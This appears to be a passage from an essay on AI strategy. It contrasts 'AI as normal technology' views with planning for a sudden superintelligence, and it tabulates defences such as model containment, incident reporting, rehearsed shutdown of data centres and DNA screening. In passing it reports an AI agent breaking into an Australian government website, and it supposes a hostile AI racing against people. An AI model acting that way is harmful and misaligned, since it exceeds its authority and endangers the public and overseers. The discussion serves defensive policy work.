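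Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and its effects to arrive much more slowly. They think people and organisations will set the pace. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They ask how trials could become faster without becoming less safe, rather than treating the delay as a reason to relax.

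In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan described AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity or the internet, rather than a separate species. Their newer essay criticises both the belief that superintelligence will remove every obstacle and the wish to keep institutions as they are. They add that some of the AI industry's strongest critics share the first belief and so concentrate on slowing AI down. The strong claim is an extreme version of that belief.

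They call for a broad set of defences and consider resilience the most neglected. Resilience is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. It could mean hospitals that can work when their computers fail, or a power grid that engineers can restart by hand. Such measures don't require anyone to predict which AI will cause trouble.

Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI can yet automate AI research. When they asked frontier agents to carry out open-ended research projects, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The researchers see a growing gap between these tasks and ones where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics, where AI has done very well. This is evidence about how soon a superintelligence might appear, but it doesn't show how fast one could build things.

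Kapoor and colleagues' case is stronger for AI's benefits, which usually need somebody's permission, than for attacks. The agent that broke into the Australian website didn't wait for Services Australia to adopt AI, while the staff who had to respond relied on a daily inbox check. Slow organisational change may therefore hold back defenders more than attackers. A hostile AI would still have to wait for chips and factories to be built, but Kapoor and colleagues are mainly concerned with human limits rather than physical ones.

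In *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, Neely (2026) raises a different objection, that organisations redesigning themselves in a hurry may remove controls they later need. For example, the notice period that delayed the vaccine meeting also gave the public a chance to see what the regulator was doing. Neely answers that doing nothing isn't neutral, because people will use the new tools anyway. That is a good reason to test changes early, while a mistake would do little damage.

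### The cost of planning for the extreme case

If there is a 2 per cent chance that the strong claim is true and that an AI will try to use such speed against people, a measure that would stop half of those attempts cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point. If the disaster would kill everyone, that reduction could justify an enormous expense. But the same arithmetic can justify almost any measure against almost any imagined disaster that is bad enough, and nobody has a reliable way to tell whether the chance is 2 per cent or 0.02 per cent.

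The measures can also do harm. A long pause would postpone new medicines along with the dangers, and Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Emergency powers can be abused. A government that believed its rival might gain a decisive strategic advantage within days would have a reason to attack first, and it might do so even if the belief was false.

Planning only for the extreme case could also make people neglect the slower ones. Counting robots and negotiating with other countries are some of the most useful things to do if a build-out takes five years, but they seem pointless if everything depends on the moment when the first superintelligence starts running.

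A company could apply Yudkowsky's 2008 assumption of absolute power to a single system, by asking whether it could still contain its most dangerous model if the model could do far more than anyone expects. That costs much less than organising a whole economy around the same assumption. The measures that are easiest to defend are therefore those that would help even if the strong claim is wrong:

| Measure | If a project takes days | If it takes months or years | Cost if the strong claim is wrong |
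|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and containing models before use | The main protection | Fewer hostile systems to deal with later | Slower releases |
| Reporting incidents within days | Helps only if it leads to action on earlier, weaker systems | Lets governments see a pattern | Staff time and false alarms |
| A rehearsed way to shut down models and data centres | Helps only if people can use it within hours | Gives people a way to interrupt a build-out | Some lost work, and a power that someone could abuse |
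| Screening DNA orders | Works if it is already running | Works, and can improve | A small cost per order |
| Secure software and backup systems | Makes it harder to seize computers | Does the same, and helps against ordinary criminals | Low, because it is useful anyway |

Incident reporting and shutdown plans are the easiest to overrate, because they can look complete on paper. Governments could test them with a drill. OpenAI's email reached Services Australia at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, so a realistic drill would send a warning at that hour and record how long it took to reach someone who could order a shutdown.
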